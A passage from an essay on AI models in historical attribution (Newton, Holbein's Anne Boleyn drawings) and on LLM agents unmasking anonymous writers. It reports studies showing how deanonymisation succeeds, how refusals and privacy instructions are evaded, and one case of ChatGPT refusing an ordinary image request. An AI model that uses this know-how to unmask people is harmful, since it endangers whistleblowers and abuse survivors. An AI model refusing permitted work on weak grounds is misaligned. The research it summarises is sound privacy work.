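Breen's own example is closer to the sketchbook. Much of Isaac Newton's large body of alchemical papers was copied, translated or summarised from other writers, whom he often didn't name. Breen used GPT-6 Astra to identify one passage as Newton's free Latin translation of part of a French alchemical text. Breen writes that the identification "seems" to be new.

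The evidence for this attribution comes from comparing the two passages. Because Newton translated freely, a reader has to look for the same ideas in the same order, and especially for odd details or mistakes that two writers would be unlikely to produce independently. Shared stock phrases are weak evidence because alchemists constantly repeated each other. That habit is also the most likely source of error. Newton and the French author might both have used a third book, perhaps one in Latin, in which case the attribution would be wrong despite the resemblance. A historian could test this by checking when the French text appeared, whether Newton owned it, and whether his version follows any peculiarity of the French.

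The claim to be first is harder to check than the match, so Breen is right to qualify it with "seems." An editor of Newton's papers may have noted the source in a file years ago, just as Zettek and Patterson had already named Chabot in an exhibit.

Breen also gave Astra a problem for which a correct answer would be much harder to recognise. The Elizabethan scholar John Dee wrote down *Liber Loagaeth*, a book he believed his assistant Edward Kelley was receiving from angels in their own language. Astra concluded that the book contains no code and is almost entirely nonsense syllables. It also compared repetition in the text with the dates in Dee's diary and concluded that Kelley got lazier after a certain point. Breen finds this believable because he considers Kelley a charlatan. Although a successful decipherment would prove that the book contains a code, failing to find one doesn't prove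 that there is none, so Astra's answer could stand for decades without anybody being able to confirm it.

### A new face for Anne Boleyn

A study of drawings by Hans Holbein the Younger shows how different the evidence is when a system compares images. Holbein drew many members of Henry VIII's court, and about 85 of the drawings survive at Windsor Castle. An eighteenth-century inscription on one of them names the sitter as Anne Boleyn, Henry's second wife. In *Reassessing Anne Boleyn and other Boleyn women in Holbein drawings using facial recognition*, published in *npj Heritage Science* in March 2026, Davies, Ugail and Stork argue that this label is doubtful and that another drawing, of an unidentified sitter, is more likely to show her.

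Karen Davies, an independent historian and novelist, started from written sources. According to WNY Chamber's *AI questions validity of famous Anne Boleyn sketch*, a University of Bradford press release, people who had seen Anne described her as dark-haired and slender, and she reportedly mentioned her "little neck" shortly before her execution. The unidentified woman fits that description better than the woman in the portrait bearing Anne's name, who is blonde and heavily built, with a double chin; the unidentified woman is slim and has dark hair. The inscription was supposedly copied from a mid-sixteenth-century original, but nobody has verified that the original existed.

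Hassan Ugail, a computer scientist at Bradford, then compared the faces using AdaFace, a deep-learning model that turned the face in each of 81 Holbein drawings into a list of 512 numbers. He did the same with a portrait of Anne's daughter, the future Elizabeth I, at about 13, which scholars attribute to William Scrots. The dark-haired woman scored 76.9 per cent for similarity to Elizabeth, within the range the researchers found among known Tudor relatives.

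That figure measures distance, so it doesn't mean there is a 76.9 per cent chance that the two were related. It is informative only when compared with the scores of other pairs. A historian who runs the YouTube channel History Calling went through several of these scores in *Has facial recognition identified Anne Boleyn in a Hans Holbein drawing*.

| Pair | Similarity |
| --- | --- |
| Anne's cousins Henry and Mary Howard, both by Holbein | 85.5% |
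| Elizabeth by Scrots and a posthumous portrait of Anne | 84.4% |
| Two Holbein drawings of Henry Howard | 84.1% |
| Elizabeth by Scrots and the dark-haired woman | 76.9% |

By this measure, a portrait of Henry Howard looks slightly more like his sister than like another portrait of him. Davies and her colleagues point out that a change of pose lowers the score, which may well be the reason. But if pose can affect the score more than the sitter's identity does, a gap of a few points between other pairs doesn't mean much. In the study's favour, unrelated men such as Thomas More and the poet Thomas Wyatt did not group with either woman or with Elizabeth, so the software was detecting more than Holbein's style.

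### What the critics object to

The art historian Bendor Grosvenor dismissed the conclusions as "statistical noise", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Did Facial Recognition Find a Lost Portrait of Anne Boleyn*. He doubted that anyone could judge family likeness between portraits of different people by different artists in different media.

David Stork of Stanford, the study's third author, argues that Holbein's drawings were "working likenesses", made as technical guides for finished portraits, so they should record bone structure and proportion more faithfully than a painting that has to please a customer. The History Calling historian replies that Holbein was running a business and might have altered a nose in the drawing if the sitter asked. Neither can establish how often, if ever, he did so.

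Even if Stork is right about the drawings, Grosvenor's objection still applies to the most important comparison, the one with Elizabeth's portrait, which is a painting by another artist. The Howard siblings are both in Holbein drawings, so their score is evidence about how the software handles two works by one artist. To show that 76.9 per cent is typical of a mother and daughter, the researchers would need to test many pairs of known relatives portrayed by different artists, and many unrelated pairs for comparison.

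*ArtFace* (2025), a study of software for identifying the sitters in historical portraits, supports both the method and the worry about it. *ArtFace* adapted general image models and face-recognition networks to paintings and achieved the best accuracy so far. But it also found surprisingly high scores for pairs of different people, typically when an artist had worked from an earlier portrait or when similar-looking sitters appeared in a similar style. Working from an earlier portrait could explain the 84.4 per cent in the table. Owen Emerson and Kate McCaffrey have proposed that the painter of the posthumous portrait of Anne borrowed Elizabeth's face for it. The History Calling historian is unconvinced, partly because the pair had a much older Elizabeth in mind. If Emerson and McCaffrey are right, the resemblance comes from the painter's shortcut and is not evidence about Anne.

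In The New York Times' *A 16th-Century Sketch Claims to Depict Anne Boleyn* (2026), Amit Roy-Chowdhury, a computer vision scientist who took no part in the Holbein study, said that algorithms trained only on photographs can introduce uncertainties when applied to art, and that there are far fewer faces in art to train them on.

Age is another problem, since Elizabeth was about 13 in her portrait and the dark-haired woman is an adult. FACES, an earlier project at the University of California, Riverside, used software to compare a likeness of Galileo with eight known portraits of him. *On Galileo's self-portrait Mentioned by Thomas Salusbury* (2023) reports that the three portraits closest in age matched less and less well, two from 1624 gave no decision, and the three of him as an old man did not match at all. In 2015, newspapers reported that FACES had matched a medal of Anne Boleyn to a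 painting, but the project's director, Conrad Rudolph, said in a statement published by the Tudor Society that the press had misinterpreted the findings.

### A family is not a person

It would be hard to identify Anne even with a perfect kinship test. If the dark-haired woman was a close relative of Elizabeth, she could have been Anne's sister Mary, or a cousin whose portrait nobody has recognised. Handwriting helped to distinguish Chabot from his companions, but here historians have to rely on written descriptions, and many women at court had dark hair and slim necks.

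Face matching also requires a reliable portrait for comparison. Charlotte Bolland, a curator at the National Portrait Gallery, told BBC News that there is no absolutely secure painted portrait of Anne from her lifetime. The researchers left out the damaged medal of 1534, which does date from her lifetime. The History Calling historian thinks they could have used a nineteenth-century drawing of it, and lists several other relatives whose portraits they might have tried, including Anne's uncle, the Duke of Norfolk.

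The paper cites modern systems that recognise parents, children and siblings with over 80 per cent accuracy, a figure that probably comes mostly from photographs. Suppose a kinship test on the Holbein drawings is 80 per cent accurate, and that 30 of the drawings show women of uncertain identity, three of whom are Anne or her close relatives. On average, the test would correctly pick out 2.4 of the three and wrongly pick out 5.4 of the other 27. A woman who passed would have less than a one in three chance of belonging to the family, and a smaller chance of being Anne. The descriptions of Anne raise those odds for the dark-haired woman, so this isn't an estimate for her. But it shows that when few of the candidates are related, most of the women picked out by a test with 80 per cent accuracy can be unrelated.

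One accuracy figure can also hide which mistakes a system makes. The University of Bradford's *AI learns to spot art fakes in five simple tests* describes a different test, on spotting art fakes with limited data, in which widely used deep-learning models rejected many genuine works while letting through fewer fakes. A museum would want to know how often a system makes each kind of mistake before it changed a label.

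The old label has defenders too. *AI Helps UK Researchers Identify Unknown Subject in Hans Holbein Drawing* reports that the Royal Collection Trust acknowledges doubt about the blonde sitter but makes two points in favour of Anne. The sitter wears a nightgown like one Henry gave Anne, and her hair may once have looked darker, because rubbing has removed pigment from it. The historian David Starkey also identified her as Anne, and notes in The Spectator's *Hans Holbein, the inventor of portraits* that the curator Kate Heard accepts this in her book on the drawings. The worn pigment weakens one of Davies's main objections to the label, but it doesn't account for the double chin.

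Davies asks why later artists would have pieced together Anne's face from relatives if a true likeness existed. The artists may not have known of a drawing in a private collection.

Ugail and Davies have claimed less in public than the headlines suggested. "We're not replacing scholarly judgement," Ugail said in the Bradford release, and Davies told the Guardian that she hoped for a debate. Their paper proposes only that the dark-haired woman deserves reconsideration. This is reasonable, mainly because of the historical evidence against the old label. The face scores add little until someone tests the method on relatives drawn by different artists.

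### Errors that nobody notices

At least the Holbein scores are on the table for critics to pick apart. Some failures leave much less to look at.

In Waddington's three sessions on the children's book *Der Giftpilz*, ChatGPT made factual errors that she could check. She also asked Google's Gemini to analyse a passage from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. It wrongly attributed the text to *The Future of War* by the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart, dated it to 1932, and described a plausible historical context to match. She doesn't give the version of Gemini or the date of the test. An agent that searched for the passage in a digitised *Mein Kampf* would probably have avoided the error, but a reader who didn't know the passage would have had no reason to suspect it.

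Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't help much. In April 2026, ChatGPT refused Waddington's request for a picture of a German soldier in 1940 but agreed to make one set in 1941. It said 1940 was more closely associated with Nazi ideology, which is an odd explanation because Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. An agent's explanation of how it made an attribution deserves the same suspicion until someone has checked the sources.

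Omissions are harder still to catch, because a reader who checks a transcription against the page will spot an invented word but won't notice a missing line without looking for it. In *The Machine's Silences*, Sanjurjo (2026) describes a year of reading nineteenth-century records of the royal prison in Havana with an unnamed AI model. The project covers twelve volumes and tens of thousands of pages. The model reads the clerks' handwriting quickly and mostly accurately, but when it goes wrong it usually leaves something out, such as a note in the margin, a second offence, or the short line recording that a prisoner had died.

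This matters for the Chabot diary because a machine would be the cheapest way to transcribe it. The most important line might be a marginal note saying that a friend had sketched the rapids. If the model skipped that note, the transcription would show no sign of the omission, and the case for Chabot would look stronger than it is.

Sanjurjo's team takes sensible precautions. They get two readings of each page, each made without seeing the other, and record their confidence for each field, such as a name or an age, instead of for the whole entry. They separate what is on the page from what somebody inferred, and they log every correction. If each reading missed 5 per cent of the marginal notes independently, both would miss only 0.25 per cent. However, two runs of the same model are unlikely to be independent, because a model that misses a faint note once will often miss it again. A second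 model, or a person reading a sample of pages, would be a better check.

Elon Danziger reports a more basic failure in *I Asked ChatGPT to Solve an 800-Year-Old Italian Mystery* (2025). After years of studying the origins of the baptistery in Florence, he had concluded that it was built for the Florentines rather than by them, and that Pope Gregory VII led the effort after his election in 1073. He then took ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through parts of his investigation to see whether they would reach the same conclusion. They could extract relevant information from dense texts but failed to combine it into a new idea.

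Danziger's essay appeared in The New York Times in December 2025 and doesn't identify the versions of the chatbots he tested, so it is poor evidence about the models of late 2026. His test also differs from the sketchbook case, because Humphries could check the name Astra gave against a diary, while Danziger judged the chatbots against his own theory, which other historians may dispute. If someone repeated the experiment with a current agent that had a search engine, it might just find the theory, which Danziger published in 2024. A fair repeat would have to cut the agent off from the theory and everything written since.

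### Which attributions are out of reach?

Breen wrote his conditions for a solvable problem two months before Humphries published, so he couldn't have fitted them to the sketchbook. The table applies them to four of the cases.

| Breen's condition | Sketchbook | 1941 message | Holbein's Anne | Baptistery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts have identified the problem | Yes, but very few | Yes | Yes | Yes |
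| The data are online | All but the Chabot diary | Partly | Drawings yes, but no secure painting of Anne | Not clear |
| The work suits the models' strengths | Yes, searching across fields | Yes, mathematics and searching | Only partly | Only partly |
| Custom computer code can help | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Someone can prove or disprove the answer | Yes, nearly | Yes | Not at present | Not without new documents |

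The last row fits the results best. The message and the sketchbook both had an outside check that the model couldn't influence, and both went well. Custom code seems to matter much less, since the sketchbook needed hardly any. Breen also names three kinds of work that meet his conditions: codebreaking, tracing texts through translations, and connecting findings from specialists in separate fields who don't know of each other's work. He thinks the last might matter most for historians, and the search for Chabot is a very good example of it.

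Breen's conditions exclude a large share of what museums and art historians do. Many attributions rest on style alone, with no diary, letter or bill to confirm them. Others have no single right answer, as when a master drew the faces and his assistants did the rest, or when a pope, a bishop and a city all contributed to a building. An agent could collect the arguments in such cases, but nobody could check its verdict the way Humphries checked Chabot's name. Breen's first condition also excludes mysteries nobody has noticed, such as unsigned albums that no historian has asked about.

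People who left few records are at a particular disadvantage. Waddington regards the text that models learn from as an archive, shaped by decisions about what was worth keeping and digitising. In June 2025 she asked four leading models about good forest management, and all four left out Indigenous methods, though these are well documented. A newer model also left them out in March 2026. In Havana, most of the prisoners are known only from the state's ledgers, and a model can read those ledgers only because Sanjurjo's colleague Yaimara Izaguirre photographed them page by page, in a country where power cuts can last for days.

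An agent that searches digitised documents for a maker will tend to find someone named in them. If a paddler or servant had made the sketchbook, Astra might well have proposed Chabot anyway.

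## Could AI unmask anonymous authors in the same way?

Chabot had been dead for 151 years when GPT-6.2 Astra named him, but many people who write anonymously are alive and want to stay unidentified. Privacy researchers use the word deanonymisation for linking an anonymous text, image or account to a named person. A model can do this by matching facts in the work against records of people's lives. It can also use stylometry, which identifies an author by measurable writing habits, such as how often they use particular words.

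Astra found Chabot by matching the places and dates in the drawings against Frobisher's diary, and Humphries compared the handwriting only afterwards. The sketchbook's captions are too short for stylometry to have helped much.

### Matching facts

Details that are ordinary on their own become rare in combination. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that a postcode, a date of birth and a sex are enough to single out 87 per cent of Americans. About 40,000 postcodes, 29,000 possible birth dates for people under 80, and two sexes make more than two billion combinations. The United States had fewer than 300 million people when Sweeney was writing, so most of them shared their combination with nobody.

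Over the years, anonymous writers may mention a city, a former employer and an unusual hobby, which together can identify them. People used to have to collect such details by hand, which was rarely worth the trouble unless the target was important. Lermen and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could do this instead, using 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the names and links and asked the agent to find each person on the open web. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the others. Each search cost one to four dollars.

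In another test, the researchers gave a system 987 LinkedIn profiles and asked it to find the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When set so that 99 per cent of its answers were right, the system found 45 per cent of the people. An older statistical method found 0.1 per cent.

These people had not hidden their identities, or the researchers couldn't have checked the answers. Someone who is trying to hide presumably gives away less. Wen and Li (2026) had the same difficulty in *AgentDoxx*. They generated 822 interviews from public information about real people, removed the names, and found that the five best systems identified 47 to 48 per cent of the people. But when they searched all 1,250 real interviews in a collection that Anthropic had released, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent. They used a smaller model for that search, which may explain some of the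 gap. Their choice of 822 people who had web pages to find probably explains much of the rest.

### Counting small words

The classic case in stylometry is *The Federalist*, 85 essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published under the shared name "Publius" in 1787 and 1788 to support the new US Constitution. Hamilton and Madison left conflicting accounts of who wrote which essays, and historians argued over twelve of them for more than a century.

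In the 1960s, the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace tried counting words to tell Hamilton's writing from Madison's. Hamilton and Madison wrote about the same politics, so words like "president" were little use. The statisticians relied mainly on small words that writers choose without much thought. Hamilton used "upon" about three times in every thousand words, while Madison used it about once in five thousand.

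Suppose a disputed essay has 2,000 words and never uses "upon". Hamilton would have used it about 6 times on average and Madison about 0.4 times. If each use is independent, the chance of finding none is e⁻⁶, or about 0.25 per cent, for Hamilton, and e⁻⁰·⁴, or about 67 per cent, for Madison. The word's absence is therefore about 270 times as likely if Madison was the author. That ratio overstates the evidence, because people tend to repeat a word they have just used. Mosteller and Wallace allowed for this repetition, combined the evidence from about thirty words, and concluded that Madison had very probably written all twelve disputed essays.

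Language models can do a version of this without anyone choosing which words to examine. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate small model from scratch on each author's books. Each model predicted new text by its own author better than text by anyone else. The researchers used this method to confirm that Ruth Plumly Thompson wrote the fifteenth *Oz* book, which originally appeared under L. Frank Baum's name.

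In both cases historians had already narrowed the choice to two people who had each left plenty of prose. Stylometry is much harder without a short list. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested an agent built on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, on news articles without bylines. When the agent had to find its own candidates, its list of 20 included the right journalist for only 1.2 per cent of articles, and it never named the right one as its final answer. Even with a database of journalists and their earlier work, it ranked the right person first only 7.8 per cent of the time.

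### Recognising a writer from one text

Newer models do far better with less help. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web search, writing samples or list of candidates. Their paper is dated 24 November, the day Humphries announced his result.

Their largest test used 15,136 reviews of papers submitted to ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Academic reviewers are usually anonymous so that they can criticise a paper without fear of reprisal from its authors. Nobody had ever published these reviews or the reviewers' names, so no model could have memorised the answers. One of the researchers had helped run the conference and could check the models' answers. There were 3,342 reviewers, and Claude Fable 5.2 named the right one for 55 per cent of the reviews. Claude Opus 5.5, released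 less than two months earlier, did so for 49 per cent, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose weights anyone can download, for 5 per cent.

Desai and colleagues also tested Fable 5.2 on 1,258 recent Reddit comments, and it named the account behind 31 per cent of them. The comments had appeared under those usernames, so this exposed nobody. But the same ability might link a person's usual account to a second one that they use to write about an illness or a bad employer.

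The models seem to recognise people whose writing was in their training data. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 69 per cent of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same Reddit community over the past year, and 2 per cent of comments by people with no recent posts there. The researchers also gave the model only reviewers' names and asked it to rate how familiar each one was. It correctly attributed 76 per cent of reviews by the people it rated most familiar and none by those it rated unknown.

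Two writers had disagreed about this earlier in the year. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that Claude Opus 4.7 identified her from the first 125 words of an unpublished column, and from a college application essay she had written 15 years before. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that its writer Tom Chivers got a similar result with part of his 2019 book. In *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, the blogger justismills replied that the models could only do this with well-known writers. He had blogged under his own name for over ten years, and Claude could not identify him even from a published post.

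Desai and colleagues' results partly support both of them. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed only 4 per cent of stories by people without a profile on the book site Goodreads, so obscurity is still a good defence for many writers. But a person can post 500 times a year about programming without being famous. The danger seems to depend on how much someone has written in places that models learn from, and on how recent the model is.

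The models don't separate style from facts the way Mosteller and Wallace did. For one scientific review, the clues Fable 5.2 cited were the reviewer's description of their own field, a specialist opinion about economic growth, and British spelling. In a test on 34 research papers, Opus 5.5 named one of the authors for 76 per cent when it read the full text. When it saw only the title and abstract and was asked to suggest people who worked on the problem, its suggestions still included an author for 53 per cent. Much of the models' apparent ability to recognise style may therefore be knowledge of who studies what.

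A model's explanation of its reasons doesn't settle this. Piper found its explanations were often "absolute nonsense", including a claim that people in her circle famously love a film she had reviewed. When Desai and colleagues checked the factual claims in explanations from four other models, outside evidence supported about 96 per cent of them. But even a true statement about a writer may not be what led the model to the name.

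This kind of recognition would not have helped identify the sketchbook's maker, because no model is likely to have learned Chabot's habits from a reel of microfilm. Forgotten makers tend to leave little published writing, so historians looking for them will mostly have to match facts. A living author with a large body of work online can be found by either method.

### How often is the name wrong?

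The table gives the errors as well as the share of correct names, because a person needs to know both before trusting one of these systems.

| Test | Who it could have been | Right name | Wrong name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Desai and colleagues, conference reviews | Anyone the model knew of | 55% | Up to 45% |
| Lermen and colleagues, agent on the web | Anyone it could find | 67% | 7% |
| Lermen and colleagues, LinkedIn profiles | About 89,000 accounts | 45% | About 0.5% |

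Desai and colleagues asked the model for a best guess even when its confidence was low, which is why the error rate is so high. Fable 5.2 also gave its confidence, which separated right guesses from wrong ones fairly well. On the recent public texts, it gave a confidence of 25 per cent or more for about a quarter of its answers, and 87 per cent of those were right. Somebody who ignored the other answers would get about 22 right names and 3 wrong ones from every 100 texts.

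A low error rate can still produce many false matches when the pool is large. Suppose a company compares an anonymous complaint with the writing of 100,000 people, using a method that wrongly matches 1 person in 1,000. It will get about 100 false matches. If the method also matches the true author, each person on the list has only about a 1 in 101 chance of having written the complaint. Among 500 people, the number assumed for the sketchbook in the earlier calculation, the same method would produce an average of 0.5 false matches.

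Lermen and colleagues' system is much more selective than that, but everyone they searched for had an account in the pool. Suppose someone checks 1,000 anonymous posts, and only 10 of the authors are in the pool. A system that finds 45 per cent of those authors will name 4 or 5 people correctly. If it also wrongly names someone for 0.5 per cent of the other 990 posts, that adds about 5 wrong names, or about half the total.

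The general formula, which Lermen and colleagues give, is:

Precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Precision is the share of the system's identifications that are right, and π is the share of searches in which the true author is in the pool. When the author is in the pool, T is how often the system names them and M is how often it names someone else. F is how often it names somebody when the author isn't in the pool. As π gets smaller, F has a greater effect on precision. A user can compensate by accepting only the most confident matches. In a test on Reddit profiles, Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only 1 search in 10,000 had a true match, their system could find about 9 per cent of the matches and be right nine times out of ten when it named someone.

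Some people are also more likely than others to be wrongly named. When Piper tested messages from friends who had published little, Claude named other members of the same friend group. She suggests that people pick up habits of style from those around them. If that happens at work, an AI could well attribute an anonymous complaint to a colleague of the real author, whom a manager would find easy to suspect. Wen and Li looked at cases in which an agent's search results included the correct name but the agent didn't choose it. In 82 per cent of them, the agent named a specific wrong person.

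### Checking a name before it does harm

Humphries could test Astra's answer because Chabot had left a diary. If the handwriting hadn't matched, he could have dropped the name without harming anyone. Even now, if somebody disproves the attribution, only a newsletter and perhaps a catalogue record would need correcting.

For a living writer, there is often no equivalent of the diary. The best evidence may be in private messages or on a home computer, and asking the person directly is risky because it tells them, and possibly others, that they are under suspicion. A denial proves little, since an actual whistleblower would deny it too. An employer who has already decided who wrote something can dismiss that person on a guess, and a stalker has no reason to wait for confirmation.

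A correct identification can do even more damage than a wrong one. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), the privacy researcher Tianshi Li describes linking 6 of 24 anonymised interviews with scientists to specific publications, some of which identified the speaker. The interviews came from the Anthropic collection that Wen and Li later searched in full. Some of the scientists had criticised their collaborators, admitted doubts about their own technical skills, or described using AI in ways that their institutions might not allow. These remarks aren't scandalous, but the scientists might well not have made them under their own names. Li also points out that the risk grows with time, because scientists who described unfinished work become easier to identify once it is published.

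### Who has a claim to anonymity?

The case for naming the maker of an old work is strongest when the maker did not choose to be anonymous. Nothing suggests that Chabot meant to hide his identity, and restoring his name gives him credit for the drawings. The same argument applies, perhaps with more force, to people whose names went unrecorded because nobody at the time thought they mattered, such as a servant who drew or a clerk who wrote his employer's speeches.

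Other authors leave their names off on purpose, and some of their reasons still apply after they die. A man may have written about an affair or informed on his neighbours. Once he is dead, he can't lose his job or his friends, so whether naming him wrongs him depends on whether a person's wishes still count after death, which philosophers dispute. Naming him can certainly hurt his children and grandchildren, who may learn something painful about the family from a stranger's newsletter without having had a chance to object.

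Governments have usually dealt with this by keeping records closed for a fixed period. The United States closes individual census returns for 72 years, and Britain for 100. Either rule would allow historians to publish Chabot's travels. A fixed period is crude, but it's a reasonable starting point for historians who use AI to name people, and they can make exceptions where a family secret is still painful. It would make sense to ask living descendants before revealing an illegitimate child born in 1930, but there would be little point in asking them about a drawing of a fort from 1808.

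Piper makes the strongest case for leaving living anonymous writers alone. She argues that societies easily make it impossible to express reasonable opinions or live in decent ways, and that anonymity is then an outcast's only protection. She gives the example of gay people like herself, who for most of American history could hardly have admitted under their own names how they lived. Anonymity also shelters people with vile opinions, but she accepts that in exchange for hearing things that people would lose their jobs for saying. Desai and colleagues add whistleblowers, activists and survivors of abuse to the people most at risk.

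There are reasons to identify some living people too. The *‘stylometry’ directory* on gwern.net lists research on tracing drug traffickers through their writing and photographs, and on using anonymous emails in criminal investigations. It also lists studies of Elena Ferrante, the Italian novelist who has chosen to keep her identity private by publishing under a pseudonym. Readers' curiosity about her is understandable, but it is a weak reason to override a choice that harms nobody. An investigator with evidence of a crime has a much better reason, and a court can at least test the identification before anyone is punished.

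Li asked Anthropic to withdraw the interviews and ask the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that they had agreed to the public release of their transcripts and had been advised not to share identifying details if they wanted anonymity. It described its removal of some details as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Anthropic clarified the dataset's description, but Li reports that it had taken no further action by 8 January 2026. Participants can fairly be held to what they agreed to, but few of them could have known how little information an agent needs to identify them.

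### Do the safeguards work?

Models could protect anonymity by refusing to name people, but current models rarely refuse. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused most often in Desai and colleagues' tests, but still for fewer than 2 per cent of texts. AI companies could evidently make refusals more common. When the researchers used Fable 5.2 through one of Anthropic's own products, it gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments, compared with 14 through the channel they used for their main results.

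More refusals would help against casual misuse, but Zhang and Zhang found that models mostly refused only overt requests. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about blocking determined users, because each step in unmasking someone looks like ordinary summarising or searching. A blanket refusal to identify anonymous authors would also have stopped Humphries. A model could make an exception for a book from 1808, but deciding whether to make one for an unsigned letter from 1960 would be harder.

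A company can also instruct its model to protect privacy. Wen and Li tried this on 143 of their interviews, all ones where at least one system had already identified the person. The average success rate fell from 75 to 22 per cent. But the instruction worked much better on some models than on others, and it often stopped a model from giving the name but not from searching for it. In 37 per cent of the cases where a system withheld the name, it had already retrieved it. In 58 per cent, it still described the person in some detail, which might be enough for a reader to identify them. Nobody can make users give that instruction to a model running on their own computer.

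Removing names from the text gives only limited protection. When Wen and Li used standard software to mask names of people, places and organisations, the average success rate fell only to 62 per cent. Replacing the telling details with false ones lowered it to 34 per cent. False details might be acceptable for some kinds of research, but they would ruin an interview as a historical source. If someone had changed the dates in Frobisher's diary to protect his dinner guests, nobody could have used it to find Chabot, and historians couldn't have trusted it for anything else.

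Writers can also ask an AI model to disguise their style. The results depend heavily on who is looking for them:

- *I Am No One* (2026) reports that rewriting guided by an author's habits cut a standard score for authorship detection from 66 to 26 on one dataset.
- Zhang and Zhang's guided rewriting cut the share of articles for which their agent had the right journalist among its top three guesses from 15.6 to 1.2 per cent.
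- Desai and colleagues tested rewriting against stronger models. Opus 5.5's success on Reddit comments fell only from 17 to 10 per cent, and it still recognised most of the fiction writers it knew best.

Rewriting a text leaves its content in place, so it does little to hide facts that point to the author. It also doesn't protect anything already published. Deleting old posts may keep them out of future models, but it doesn't remove what existing models have learned from them.

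Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites make it harder to copy their users' posts in bulk, and Wen and Li want developers to test whether a model can identify anonymous authors before they release it. Both seem worth doing, though models people can already download will remain available. The surest protection for material that isn't yet public is still to keep it closed. Archivists have long done that with sensitive papers, and they may now have to do it with interviews and letters that they would once have released after blacking out the names. Historians would then wait longer for some of their best sources on ordinary life.
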